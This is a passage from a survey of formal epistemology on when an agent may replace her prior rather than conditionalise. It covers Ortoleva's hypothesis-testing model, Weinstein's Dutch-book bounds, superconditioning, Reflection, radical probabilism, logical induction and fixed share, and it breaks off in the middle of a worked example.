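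The argument also does not rule out a fixed prior that nobody could compute. The mathematicians Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin developed one that gives some weight to every computable pattern and eventually learns whichever is true. A program can approximate its probabilities for whole sequences from below, with ever greater accuracy. Sterkenburg hoped that this weaker kind of computability might be enough for a universal method, but he found that it does not extend to the conditional probabilities an agent needs to make predictions. If one loosens the standard enough to include those, the diagonal construction works against the wider class of methods too.

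Even a prior of this kind leaves out some hypotheses, because it assumes the world follows a pattern of a certain computable type. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Colin Howson, who traces this point to David Hume's work on induction. A prior can favour some ways of extending the past into the future only by neglecting others, so even an agent with unlimited computing power must start with assumptions that could be wrong.

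## Replacing a prior that has failed a test

An agent may begin to doubt her prior before anyone has suggested a better hypothesis. If she takes a coin to be fair and it lands heads five times in a row, she has seen an event to which she gave a probability of about 3 per cent. Statisticians who use significance tests reject a hypothesis when it makes the data that improbable. An agent who tested her own prior in this way would conditionalise until events became too surprising, and then choose a different prior.

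### Ortoleva's hypothesis-testing model

The economist Ortoleva formalized this policy. His example is an investor who bases her portfolio on an economic model that assigns a very low probability to a financial crisis. When a crisis comes, she may decide that she was using the wrong model and look for another instead of updating it.

The agent has a list of candidate priors, with a weight for each. The weights add up to 1, and Ortoleva calls them a prior over priors. She also has a threshold between 0 and 1. She then proceeds as follows:

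1. Before she has any evidence, she adopts the candidate with the greatest weight and makes all her decisions by it.
2. When she has evidence E, she checks what probability her adopted prior gave to E. If it is above the threshold, she conditionalises that prior on E.
3. If it is at or below the threshold, she returns to the full list and multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to E. She adopts the candidate with the highest product and conditionalises it on E.

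In the coin example, the candidates are "fair" and "biased", with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent in earlier sections combined them into a single prior, so her credence in heads on the first toss was 0.54. Ortoleva's agent reasons from one candidate at a time, starting with "fair", so she gives heads a probability of 0.5. The table follows both agents through a run of heads, with a threshold of 0.05.

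| Heads in a row | Probability of the run if the coin is fair | Ortoleva's agent: probability of heads next | Bayesian who averages: probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.9 | 0.82 |

After four heads, the weight of "biased" multiplied by the probability it gave the run is 0.066, compared with 0.056 for "fair". Ortoleva's agent would therefore choose "biased" if she returned to her list of priors, but she doesn't return to it, because "fair" gave the run a probability of 0.063, which is above her threshold. The fifth head brings that probability below the threshold, so she switches to "biased" and her probability for heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.9. If the sixth toss lands tails, she goes back to "fair" and 0.5, while the probability for heads of a Bayesian who averages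 over the priors drops only to 0.62.

Because she always applies the original weights to all of her evidence, the order in which she receives it should not affect her final credences. Luo and Qian (2022) show this in *Conditional Hypothesis Testing Systems under Non-Bayesian Updating*.

A Bayesian with the same list would average the candidates instead of choosing one. Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might use only one. Working out the predictions of every economic model takes a lot of effort, people tend to disregard unlikely possibilities, and they may prefer a simple theory. He also cites research suggesting that complex theories can lead people to overfit their data and make worse predictions. Most of these reasons apply to agents with limited abilities. Someone who could easily calculate with the whole list would have less reason to ignore most of it, and with two hypotheses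 about a coin the calculation is easy.

Other economists have varied the model. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), the agent compares her current model with a rival and switches if the data were sufficiently more probable under the rival. Each head is 1.8 times as probable on "biased" as on "fair", so the ratio is 10.5 after four heads. If she required a ratio of 10, she would switch after the fourth head. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an unlikely signal also makes the agent reconsider, but she still follows Bayes' rule, applied to an enlarged set of models.

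### How little Dynamic Coherence rules out

An agent who switches candidates after five heads violates dynamic consistency, the axiom from which economists derive conditionalisation. Ortoleva replaces it with an axiom he calls Dynamic Coherence. Suppose that learning A would make the agent certain of B, learning B would make her certain of C, and learning C would make her certain of A. Dynamic Coherence requires her to have the same preferences after learning C as after learning A. The same goes for circular chains of any length.

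Ortoleva proves that an agent who maximises expected utility and satisfies consequentialism obeys Dynamic Coherence if and only if some list of weighted candidate priors and some threshold reproduce her behaviour. The threshold can be zero if and only if she is also dynamically consistent. In that case she conditionalises on any event she had given positive probability, and chooses a new prior only after an event she had given probability zero.

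Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, illustrate a model of this kind with a coin that lands on its edge. The agent ranks her hypotheses in advance. She first considers only heads and tails, then the edges, and then certain marked spots where the coin might land. After a surprise, she adopts the highest-ranked hypothesis that allows for what happened. They prove that this rule is a special case of Ortoleva's model with a threshold of zero.

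Dynamic Coherence requires very little when the threshold is above zero. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers an agent who never rules out a possibility that her evidence leaves open. If learning A makes her certain of B, then B must be true whenever A is. Suppose that learning each event in a chain makes her certain of the next, and learning the last makes her certain of the first. Each event is then contained in the next, and the last in the first, so they are all the same event. The axiom therefore requires only that she have the same preferences after learning an event as after learning that same event.

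Weinstein observes that the list of candidates can be chosen to fit almost any reaction by such an agent. Suppose she responds to five heads by becoming nearly certain that all later tosses will land tails. We can represent her by adding a candidate that makes five heads followed by all tails likely, and giving it enough weight that she chooses it after the five heads. The threshold can also be anything below 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out an agent who changes her prior after fairly ordinary events.

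Ortoleva requires that one candidate always rank first when the agent returns to her list, because otherwise his model would fit every agent who maximises expected utility. Weinstein objects that even with this requirement the model excludes little. The predictions for the coin were definite because the example fixed the candidates, weights and threshold beforehand. An economist who inferred them from the agent's behaviour could have fitted the model to many other responses to five heads.

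### How much a rare change of prior can cost

Weinstein asks how inconsistent an agent becomes if she usually conditionalises but occasionally replaces her prior. He measures the inconsistency by the size of the sure loss a bookmaker could arrange.

His agent observes a fixed number of events, one at a time. At each stage she has a probability function over the sequences that are still possible, and she accepts any bet whose expected value by that function is zero or more. A paradigm shift, in his terminology, is a stage at which her new function does not come from the previous one by conditionalising. For any Dutch book against her,

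sure loss ≤ α × L,

where α is the probability, by her initial beliefs, that she will ever undergo a shift. L is the most that the bets she makes after a shift could together win or lose in any one sequence of events. If she expects a shift only 5 per cent of the time and will risk at most $100 after one, nobody can guarantee that she loses more than $5.

The proof bounds her expected loss, calculated from her initial beliefs. Every bet she accepts before any shift has an expected value of at least zero, because until then she has only conditionalised. A shift has probability α, and the bets she makes after it can lose her at most L, so her expected total loss is at most α × L. A loss she suffers in every case cannot be larger than her expected loss, so it is also at most α × L.

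Take Ortoleva's agent and a game of six tosses, in which the only shift that matters is the one after five heads. At the outset she gives that run a probability of 1/32. A bookmaker who knows her policy can arrange three bets:

- Before the tosses, she sells for 50p a bet that pays £1 if the sixth toss lands heads. The bet is called off, and she returns the money, unless the first five tosses all land heads.
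- She also pays 1.25p for a side bet that pays 40p if the first five tosses land heads.
- If they do, she buys a £1 bet on heads for the sixth toss at her new price of 90p.

After five heads, the two bets on the sixth toss cancel out and leave her 40p down. The side bet returns 40p, so she loses only the 1.25p she paid for it, which she also loses if the run does not occur. The most she could lose on the bet she made after the shift is 90p, so Weinstein's limit is 90p/32, or about 2.8p.

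Weinstein proves a second limit from the bets made before the shift. Each bet has one part that depends on what happens after a shift and another that does not. The total of the parts that depend on it can replace L in the formula. In the example, that total is the bet on the sixth toss, on which she could win or lose 50p, and the limit falls to about 1.6p. Weinstein thinks the first limit is more useful in practice. An agent knows when she has changed her prior and can then keep her stakes low, but to control the earlier bets she would have to know that a shift was coming.

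A bet is shift-protected, in Weinstein's terms, if its result does not depend on anything that happens after a later shift. The side bet is an example, because it is settled as soon as the fifth toss lands. For all such bets, the agent makes the same decisions as a Bayesian with a suitably chosen fixed prior. Weinstein constructs that prior by multiplying the probabilities that the agent would give to each next event as it came. In the example, this prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, except that after five heads it gives 0.9 for the sixth. Every Dutch book contains at least one unprotected bet, so the agent can avoid a sure loss by refusing unprotected bets.

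The fixed prior has to include every model she might ever adopt. Her own initial belief, that the coin is fair, can be much simpler, and Weinstein considers this a reason to describe her as changing her mind. He adds that when we say somebody believes a coin's tosses are independent, we do not normally mean that she would keep believing it however long heads and tails alternated.

The calculation with Lewis's bets showed that an agent who changes her prior only after something improbable can lose only a little. Weinstein extends the point to any combination of bets and any number of shifts. It is less clear that a small sure loss is a small fault. Someone who thinks the loss matters only because it reveals conflicting attitudes can reply that losing 1.25p reveals the conflict just as well as losing £1 would. Weinstein argues that an agent who insists on perfect consistency may neglect the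 more important task of improving her beliefs. His limit applies only to losses that a bookmaker can guarantee. If the coin is in fact fair and the agent pays 90p for the bet on the sixth toss, she will lose 40p on average, so a poor choice of new prior could cost her far more than inconsistency does.

### Testing too many patterns

The limit depends on the probability that any shift will occur, which differs from Ortoleva's threshold. If the coin is fair, each sequence of five tosses has a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03, so an agent with a threshold of 0.05 will reject "fair" after five tosses however they land. With only two candidates this does no harm, because she adopts "fair" again unless all five are heads.

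The result is very different with a longer list. Suppose she gives "fair" a weight of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 equally among 32 other candidates, one for each possible sequence of five tosses. Each candidate assigns probability 1 to the coin repeating its sequence forever. After five tosses, the product for "fair" is 0.4/32, or 0.0125, and the product for the candidate that matches the tosses is 0.6/32, or about 0.019. She will therefore abandon "fair" whatever happens, so α is 1. Before the tosses, she will sell for 50p a bet that pays £1 if the sixth toss lands the same way as the first. After five tosses, she will be certain that it will, so she will buy the bet back for £1 and lose 50p whichever way the coin has landed.

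Weinstein compares this mistake to testing many hypotheses without correcting for their number. If an agent watches for 20 independent patterns, each with a 5 per cent chance of appearing by accident, the chance that at least one appears is about 64 per cent. With $100 at stake, the limit on her sure loss is about $64 instead of $5.

If she cannot list in advance every pattern that would impress her, she cannot calculate α directly, but Weinstein shows how she can control it as she goes along. When she begins to suspect a pattern, she specifies which future results would lead her to adopt it and uses her original prior to work out how probable those results now are. She keeps a running total of these probabilities and makes sure that it can never exceed, say, 0.05, whatever the results. Weinstein proves that the overall probability of a shift is then also at most 0.05.

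For example, suppose the first six tosses alternate between heads and tails. The agent decides to accept this pattern if it continues for the next six tosses, which would happen one time in 64 with a fair coin. The pattern fails. Later she suspects that the coin has begun to land only heads, and decides to accept this if the next five tosses are heads, which uses another 1/32. She has now used 0.047 of her 0.05. Before adopting any further pattern of this kind, she would have to see it hold for the next nine tosses.

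Under this procedure, the tosses that suggested a pattern cannot also confirm it. Weinstein's agent therefore does not have to judge how low the pattern's initial credence should be, as she would if she replayed all her evidence under a new prior. However, she has to wait for more tosses, so someone who cannot collect more data cannot use the procedure.

### How statisticians treat a prior that fits badly

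The statistician I. J. Good thought a careful person could avoid most changes of prior by using his "device of imaginary results". She considers the results she might get, works out what she would believe after each, and chooses a prior whose conclusions she could accept in every case. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo discusses the device in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?*, on her blog Error Statistics.

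The agent with the prior of 0.9 might first imagine ten heads in a row. Her credence that the coin is fair would fall to about 0.02, which may seem reasonable. She might next imagine ten tosses that alternate perfectly instead. Her credence that the coin is fair would rise above 0.999, and she would still give heads a probability of about 0.5 on the next toss. If she could not accept that, she should add a hypothesis about alternation before the tosses begin.

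A person can't imagine every possible result in advance, because even a hundred coin tosses can land in more than 10³⁰ ways. Weinstein compares a strict Bayesian to a chess player who must choose a response to every possible position before the game starts. Good conceded in 1971 that a person could sometimes change a prior in light of actual results. He appealed to "rationality of type II", which takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes.

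Dennis Lindley, a leading subjective Bayesian, said that he modified a prior if it led to an unacceptable posterior. Deborah Mayo worries that this invites people to adjust their priors until they get the conclusions they want. David Cox saw nothing inherently inconsistent in changing a prior after seeing data, but warned that people can make even very surprising effects seem plausible afterwards.

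The statistician Stephen Senn argues that if any possible result would make someone want to change her prior, that prior was wrong from the start, even for results that would not have troubled her. On his reading, de Finetti's theory does not allow an agent to go "back to the drawing board".

Senn is particularly concerned about priors that pass their test. Suppose the agent starts with the prior of 0.9 but intends to replace it with the even prior if she sees three heads. The coin lands heads twice and then tails, so she keeps the original prior and reports a credence of 0.93 that the coin is fair. Someone who would have kept that prior whatever happened would report the same figure. Senn thinks the first agent's conclusion is too strong because it does not reflect her readiness to abandon the prior. If she had given the two priors equal weight from the beginning, her credence would be 0.78.

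Weinstein's limit does not resolve Senn's complaint. It applies to how much an agent could lose by switching priors, whereas Senn is concerned with how confident the agent should be when she has not switched. Frequentists try to deal with the corresponding problem by accounting for their search for a model in the error rates they report. Bayesians have not traditionally calculated such rates, though Weinstein's α is one.

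Andrew Gelman, replying to Mayo, defends revising a model after seeing its results. He treats a statistical model as a placeholder. The statistician fits it to the data and examines the conclusions. If some do not make sense, she must have information that she left out of the model, so she improves the model and fits it again. Gelman and Cosma Shalizi have defended this kind of model checking as a central part of Bayesian practice. One common check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real data. If twenty coin tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, a statistician could simulate many sets of twenty tosses of a fair coin and count how often the result changes from one toss to the next in each set. About one set in 500,000 would alternate throughout.

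Gelman objects to singling out the prior for suspicion. Assumptions about how the data arise, such as the independence of the tosses, are just as open to revision. In the broad sense of "prior" used here, those assumptions are part of the prior anyway.

Unlike Ortoleva's procedure, model checking does not require a list of alternatives. Suppose a coin lands heads 61 times in a hundred. A fair coin would produce at least that many heads less than 2 per cent of the time, so a conventional test at the 5 per cent level rejects "fair". But the result is far less likely under "biased", which implies about ninety heads. An agent who conditionalises on the result moves from 0.9 to near certainty that the coin is fair, and Ortoleva's agent keeps choosing "fair" from her list. A statistician who checks the model would probably suspect that the coin lands heads about 60 per cent of the time, and add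 that hypothesis.

Johannesson argues in *Classical vs. Bayesian statistics* that testing and conditionalising can conflict. If someone who rejects a hypothesis must not become more confident in it than he was before, then in certain situations he must either start with trivial or incoherent credences or fail to conditionalise. The conflict arises with the 61 heads because the test compares the result with what a fair coin would usually do, whereas conditionalising compares how well the available hypotheses predicted it.

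If all the available hypotheses are wrong, conditionalising may not give the best predictions. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) has an example in which a Bayesian comes to rely entirely on one of two inaccurate models. A learner who reacts more strongly to one kind of observation than to the other settles on a mixture of the two models, which is closer to the truth. But if the difference in her reactions is too great, she ends up with the same model as the Bayesian. To choose the right difference, she would need to know something about the errors in her models, and she could use that knowledge to improve the models themselves.

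Gelman's procedure is flexible because it has no fixed rule for when a conclusion fails to "make sense" or for what should replace the model. For the same reason, the statistician usually cannot say beforehand how likely she is to change the model, so she cannot calculate Weinstein's limit. She could calculate it if she decided in advance which checks to run and which results would count as failures, but she would then be less free to notice things she had not expected.

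### Whether people average or select

*Alternatives to Bayesian Updating* (Ortoleva, 2024), a review of the field, distinguishes departures from Bayes' rule that arise because people question their priors from those that arise from biases or mistakes. The urn experiments described earlier tested how people respond to possibilities they had not considered. Other experiments have examined what people do when they know all the possible models but not which one is true.

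For *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States online. A computer randomly chose one of two "robots", each with its own plan for filling two bags, A and B, with six purple or orange balls. It then randomly chose a bag and drew a ball from it. The participants saw both plans and the colour of the ball, but did not know which robot or bag the computer had chosen. They estimated the probability that the ball came from bag A. The experimenters told them the correct probability under each robot's plan, so that arithmetic errors would not obscure the results.

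In one task, Robot 1 put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while Robot 2 put five in bag A and one in bag B. Different methods would give the following estimates.

| Method | Probability of bag A after a purple ball | Probability of bag A after an orange ball |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two robots' predictions by Bayes' rule | 60% | 43% |
| Average them equally, whatever the ball | 54% | 40% |
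| Use only the robot that made the ball more probable | 83% | 63% |

Over seven such tasks, 33 per cent of estimates were within two percentage points of the answer given by the better-fitting model alone. Another 18 per cent matched the equal average, and 12 per cent matched the worse-fitting model, which Aina and Schneider attribute mainly to mistakes in judging which fitted better. Only 8 per cent matched the Bayesian answer. The average estimate was still within about five percentage points of the Bayesian one, so averages alone would not have shown how few people reasoned that way. More than 40 per cent of participants used the same method in all seven tasks.

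Someone who always selects the better-fitting model becomes more confident in bag A whichever colour she sees. Her probability rises from 50 per cent before the draw to either 83 or 63 per cent afterwards. Bayesian updating cannot have this effect, because an agent who knew that her credence was about to rise should have raised it already. A bookmaker could buy a £1 bet on bag A from her for 50p and sell it back after the draw for at least 62p. She is certain to change her beliefs in a non-Bayesian way, so Weinstein's α is again 1. Participants gave 300 pairs of estimates for the same robots and different colours, and in half of these pairs both estimates moved in the same direction.

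In follow-up studies, selecting the better-fitting model was still the most common method when participants had to reveal the predictions themselves, when the models did not conflict, and even when a third model offered the correct Bayesian answer. The experiments therefore support Ortoleva's assumption that many people reason from one model at a time, but not his threshold, because participants selected a model after a single ball that was not improbable under either robot. Participants also had not been relying on one of the models beforehand, so the experiments could not measure how much contrary evidence people need before they abandon a prior they have used for some time.

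A second question is whether people treat their latest credence as a complete summary of what they have learned, as the sequential version of conditionalisation requires. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested this with two decks of cards, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants saw four cards from one deck and, after each card, estimated the probability that the deck was the mostly blue one. In a separate task, the experimenter gave them a starting probability and showed them only one card.

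Sarnoff could then compare two estimates from the same person. Suppose a participant reached 70 per cent after two cards and then saw a blue card. If her credence summarised everything she had learned, her next estimate should match the one she gave when she was told the probability was 70 per cent and shown a blue card. Participants gave more extreme estimates when they had reached the starting figure themselves. When each card had a 60 per cent chance of matching its deck's main colour, and the last card agreed with the majority, the average gap was about 4 percentage points after three cards and 7 after four. When the chance was 80 per cent, the gap was about 4 points after three cards and nearly 14 after four.

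The order of the cards affected a smaller group, between a quarter and a third of participants. They overreacted when the last card conflicted with the earlier ones, and often judged the less likely deck to be the more likely one. The rest generally gave similar answers whatever the order.

Sarnoff suggests that people consider the whole set of cards each time instead of building on their last estimate. Two blue cards and an orange one should leave a person with the same credence as a single blue card, because the orange card cancels out one of the blue ones. But participants gave higher estimates when more cards had accumulated, even after Sarnoff allowed for differences in their previous credences.

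A participant who went back over all the cards, as ur-prior conditionalisation requires, might depart from her last estimate to correct an earlier mistake. Correcting mistakes cannot be the whole explanation, because in the treatment with weaker cards the gap remained among people whose first estimate was exactly right. The screen also made it easy to reconsider the evidence, because it showed all the cards drawn so far but not the participant's earlier estimates.

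## Redescribing a change of prior as learning

Weinstein's agent replaces a prior that has failed a test, yet she makes many of the same bets as a Bayesian with a suitably chosen fixed prior. Some Bayesians would generalise this. They may argue that if an agent had a good reason to change her prior, a large enough prior would already have included that reason as possible evidence, along with the right response to it. On this view, she conditionalised a larger prior than the one she had written down, rather than re-selecting her prior.

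If that were always true, the dispute about changing priors would be mostly about wording, since every sensible change would count as learning under a fixed prior. The claim's significance depends on how freely one may construct the larger prior.

### When a larger prior exists

Two statisticians, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, found the exact condition for a single change of credences. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, start with an old probability function P and a new one P*. They look for a larger space that divides the old possibilities more finely and contains some proposition E. The probability function on this space must agree with P at the outset and with P* after conditioning on E. They prove that such a space exists if and only if there is a number B, at least 1, such that

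P*(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every possibility ω.

There must be a limit, B, to how many times more probable any possibility becomes. This condition is necessary because the new credence in ω multiplied by the probability of E equals the probability of "ω and E", which cannot exceed the old credence in ω. B can therefore be 1 divided by the probability of E. Philosophers call this way of representing a change superconditioning.

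Suppose the agent with the coin lowers her credence in "fair" from 0.9 to 0.5 before anyone has tossed it. Her credence in "biased" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of five, so B can be 5. To construct the larger prior, we imagine a bell that had a one-in-five chance of ringing.

| | Bell rings | Bell stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Biased | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

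The totals on the right match her old credences. If she conditionalises on the bell's ringing, she gets 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. We can therefore describe her as having learned something, although there was no bell.

The construction always works when there are finitely many possibilities and each had positive credence before the change, because the largest ratio of new credence to old can serve as B. It works even if a credence drops from 0.9 to 0.001, or if the change was caused by a blow to the head. The theorem therefore cannot be used to distinguish sensible changes of prior from senseless ones, and the existence of a larger prior is no evidence that the agent learned anything.

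The construction fails if the new function gives positive credence to something that had none before. In Meacham's example of an agent who hears of a third theory, no value of B works, because any multiple of zero is zero. A defender of the larger prior must then say that the agent's original credences of 0.4 and 0.6 were not her real ones, because she already had some credence in a theory she had never heard of.

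It can also fail when there are infinitely many possibilities, even if all of them had positive credence. Diaconis and Zabell's example uses two distributions for counts, the Poisson and the geometric. If someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, the number of heads beforehand follows a geometric distribution. Ten heads are about 4,800 times as likely under this distribution as under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and twenty heads are about three trillion times as likely. The ratio grows without limit, so nobody can get from the Poisson distribution to the geometric one by conditioning, although they can get from the geometric to the Poisson.

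### A whole set of possible posteriors

The bell made the change from 0.9 to 0.5 look like learning only because we also invented what the agent would have believed if it had stayed silent. According to the table, she would then have been certain that the coin was fair. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, removes this freedom by specifying in advance all the credence functions that the agent might move to. He proves that a larger space can represent the whole set of possible changes, with one proposition for each, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of the possible posteriors:

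P(ω) = B₁ × P₁(ω) + … + Bₙ × Pₙ(ω) for every possibility ω.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each weight is the probability, in the larger space, of the proposition that would lead to the corresponding posterior.

One half of the proof is the ordinary rule that an agent's probability for something is the average of her conditional probabilities for it. For the other half, Huttegger divides each possibility ω into n parts and gives the first part the probability B₁ × P₁(ω), the second B₂ × P₂(ω), and so on. Conditioning on the set of all the first parts then gives P₁.

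Now suppose the agent with the prior of 0.9 foresees that she will move to 0.5 whatever happens. Her only possible posterior is 0.5, so the weighted average of her possible posteriors is 0.5, not 0.9. No prior over a larger set of possibilities can therefore represent this change as learning. The same would be true if she had a hundred possible posteriors, all below 0.9.

Whether a change of prior passes the test for learning depends on which possibilities the model includes. Lewis's bookmaker exploited an agent who planned to switch to the even prior after three heads and otherwise to conditionalise. Her credence that the coin is fair will be 0.15 after three heads and 0.97 after at least one tail. If the model includes only "fair" and "biased", she passes, because weights of about 0.08 and 0.92 average these figures to her current credence of 0.9. Once the model also includes the tosses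 that trigger her change of prior, the weights have to match her probabilities for them, since she will be certain of either three heads or at least one tail. She gives three heads a probability of 0.185, so the average is 0.81 and she fails.

The result also applies to the agent who held 0.61 on Monday and 0.15 on Tuesday. If we consider only the credences she actually held, Huttegger shows that both could come from conditioning one prior on different evidence, provided that this prior gave positive credence to everything that either day's credences did. She could even have been certain on Monday that the coin was fair and certain on Tuesday that it was biased. A stricter condition applies to the full range of credences she might have held on each day. No common prior exists if some bet looks favourable on every credence function she might have held on Monday and unfavourable on every one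 she might have held on Tuesday. If she was bound to hold 0.61 on Monday and 0.15 on Tuesday, one such bet costs 40p and pays £1 if the coin is fair.

### Reflection and the martingale property

Huttegger's equation is a generalisation of van Fraassen's Reflection principle. In the original principle, the weights are the agent's present credences about what she will later believe. If she thinks it 54 per cent likely that her credence in "fair" will be 0.833 after the next toss and 46 per cent likely that it will be 0.978, her credence now should be

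0.54 × 0.833 + 0.46 × 0.978 = 0.9.

These are the figures for an agent with the prior of 0.9 who intends to conditionalise on one toss, so she satisfies Reflection. Huttegger's version requires only that suitable weights exist, so it applies even to an agent who has no opinion about her future credences. The two versions agree if each possible posterior would assign probability 1 to her having adopted it.

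That assumption about self-knowledge is controversial. Rescorla has investigated how Reflection, conditionalisation and Dutch books are related when agents know less about their own credences, and van Fraassen (2023) discusses this work in *Reflection and conditionalization*. Huttegger uses a case from the recent literature to show what can go wrong. An agent will end up with one of two credence functions. If she ends up with the first, she will be 90 per cent confident that she has the second, and vice versa. A prior that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 is the average of the two, so a larger prior can represent the change. But either posterior would leave her badly wrong about which credences she has, and Huttegger concludes that nobody should treat the change as legitimate learning.

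He therefore regards his condition as necessary for rational learning but not sufficient. This seems right, and simpler cases support it. Suppose a pill will move the agent's credence about the coin from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95, with equal probability and no connection to the coin. This change satisfies his condition if we consider only her credence about the coin, even though she learns nothing from the pill.

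Reflection compares an agent's credence now with her credence at one later time. The martingale property extends the comparison to a whole sequence of credences. At every stage,

expected next credence in H, given the credences so far = present credence in H.

The term comes from the theory of gambling, where a martingale represents the fortune of someone playing a fair game. The player's expected fortune after the next round always equals what she has now. The agent who conditionalises on coin tosses meets this condition at every stage. If the first toss lands heads, for example, her credence of 0.833 is the probability-weighted average of the 0.735 she would hold after a second head and the 0.962 she would hold after a tail. An observer can check for this property without knowing how a forecaster arrives at her credences, and researchers have applied such checks to language models.

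### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Brian Skyrms used these conditions to evaluate agents who have no fixed rule for updating. He was developing Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. Jeffrey thought that observation rarely, if ever, makes someone certain of a proposition that captures what she has observed. In *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (published online in 2022), Skyrms describes the view as a form of fallibilism.

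Diaconis and Zabell give an example of the learning Jeffrey had in mind. A listener about to hear a recording of Shakespeare knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of one half. After hearing the voice, she thinks it is fairly likely, though not certain, to be Olivier's. She recognises the voice directly and cannot list the features that persuaded her. Diaconis and Zabell say that demanding such a list for her to condition on would be a "logician's parody" of what happened.

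Skyrms called this "black box" learning because nobody can see what happens between the old credences and the new ones. A radical probabilist cannot require the listener to have followed a rule for updating on evidence, because there is no statement of the evidence to apply the rule to. But without some other requirement, she could describe any arbitrary change in credences as learning.

The missing requirement is dynamic coherence, meaning here that the agent's present credences and her possible future ones do not together allow a Dutch book. According to *The structure of radical probabilism* (1996), this gives the view enough structure to establish the value of knowledge and the long-run convergence of degrees of belief. The convergence follows from the martingale property. A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so a coherent agent should be certain that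 her credence in any given proposition will converge to some limit, though she need not be certain that this limit matches the truth.

To illustrate the value of knowledge, suppose the agent must choose between 85p in cash and a bet that pays £1 if the coin is fair. With a credence of 0.9, she values the bet at 90p. If she can watch one toss first, she will take the cash after heads and the bet after tails, which raises her expected payment to 90.9p. If she instead foresees that her credence will move to 0.5 whatever happens, she knows she will take the cash, which by her present standards costs her 5p. She should therefore welcome learning, as long as it is free, but not a predictable change of prior.

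The agent can meet these conditions and still be open to changing her prior, even by a large amount. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she will reconsider her standards and move to 0.5. She satisfies Reflection if her expected credence in the remaining cases is about 0.94. However, she cannot expect the change to go in a particular direction on average.

In an earlier defence of Reflection, Huttegger presents it as a requirement on agents who regard their own updating as rational. It therefore applies to the agent who plans to re-select a prior, but not to the one who expects to take a mind-altering pill.

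### Logical induction

Uncertainty about mathematics creates a different problem for the larger prior. The claim "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, so any function that obeys the laws of probability must give it 1 or 0 from the start. Someone who has not done the calculation might reasonably have a credence of 0.1. Her credence will change when she finishes the calculation, but she cannot be conditionalising a coherent prior, because no coherent prior would have given the claim 0.1.

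*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to evaluate such changes by treating an agent's credences as market prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and on day n the agent will buy or sell it at a price equal to her credence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction produces more and more theorems.

A trader is a program that buys and sells each day based on the prices so far, and it can profit from the agent's mistakes. A trader is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the day number. It exploits the agent if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible profits and losses are those under every way the sentences could be true or false that the theorems have not yet ruled out. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit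 her.

This requirement is weaker than immunity to every Dutch book. A bookmaker who recognises all logical truths could exploit an agent with a credence of 0.1 in a provable claim about π. The criterion protects only against strategies that an efficient program could find, and even these may win some money, as long as their winnings do not grow without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable agent can meet the criterion. Their algorithm simulates many traders, puts each on a budget and combines them into one. It then finds prices that limit the combined trader's gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so its total gain can never exceed $1. Such prices exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, it does neither at some price in between.

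The resulting agent has properties that resemble Reflection. Her present credence in a sentence comes to match her expected future credence in it. She also comes to trust her later self. Supposing that she will later be more than 95 per cent confident of a claim, she gives it a probability of at least about 95 per cent. Sentences that refer paradoxically to her own future credences are an exception. An example is a sentence that is true only if she will give it a probability below 0.5.

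These results describe the long run and apply to patterns of sentences that an efficient program can list. They do not guarantee that her credence in a particular sentence is sensible on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and call their account "ultimately impractical".

Logical induction nonetheless shows that a kind of coherence over time is possible without conditionalising a fixed prior. The agent can still condition her credences on a further axiom, and the result is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. But her credences change from day to day because new theorems arrive and she has had longer to think. Superconditioning cannot redescribe these changes, since it needs a starting function that obeys the laws of probability, and her credences may obey them fully only in the limit.

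The algorithm itself never changes, as a defender of fixed priors might point out, but it is a procedure for producing credences, not a probability function that already contains them. If any fixed procedure counts as a prior, an agent who switches between priors according to a program also has a fixed prior, and the claim that priors should stay fixed no longer rules out her switching.

### Fixed share

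Fixed share, a simple method that the computer scientists Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995, seems to return part of the way to its original prior after every observation. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) explains that the method is meant for data whose character may change over time. The aim is to predict almost as well as someone who, with hindsight, divided the data into segments and used the best forecaster for each.

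In the coin example, the two forecasters are "fair" and "biased". After each toss, the method updates their weights by Bayes' rule and then mixes in some of the starting weights:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α × starting weight.

The number α is between 0 and 1. (The original algorithm starts with equal weights and moves the shared weight only to other forecasters. This more general version comes from later work.) With a starting weight of 0.9 on "fair" and α equal to 0.1, one step after a head goes as follows:

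1. Bayes' rule lowers the weight on "fair" from 0.9 to 0.45/0.54, or 0.833.
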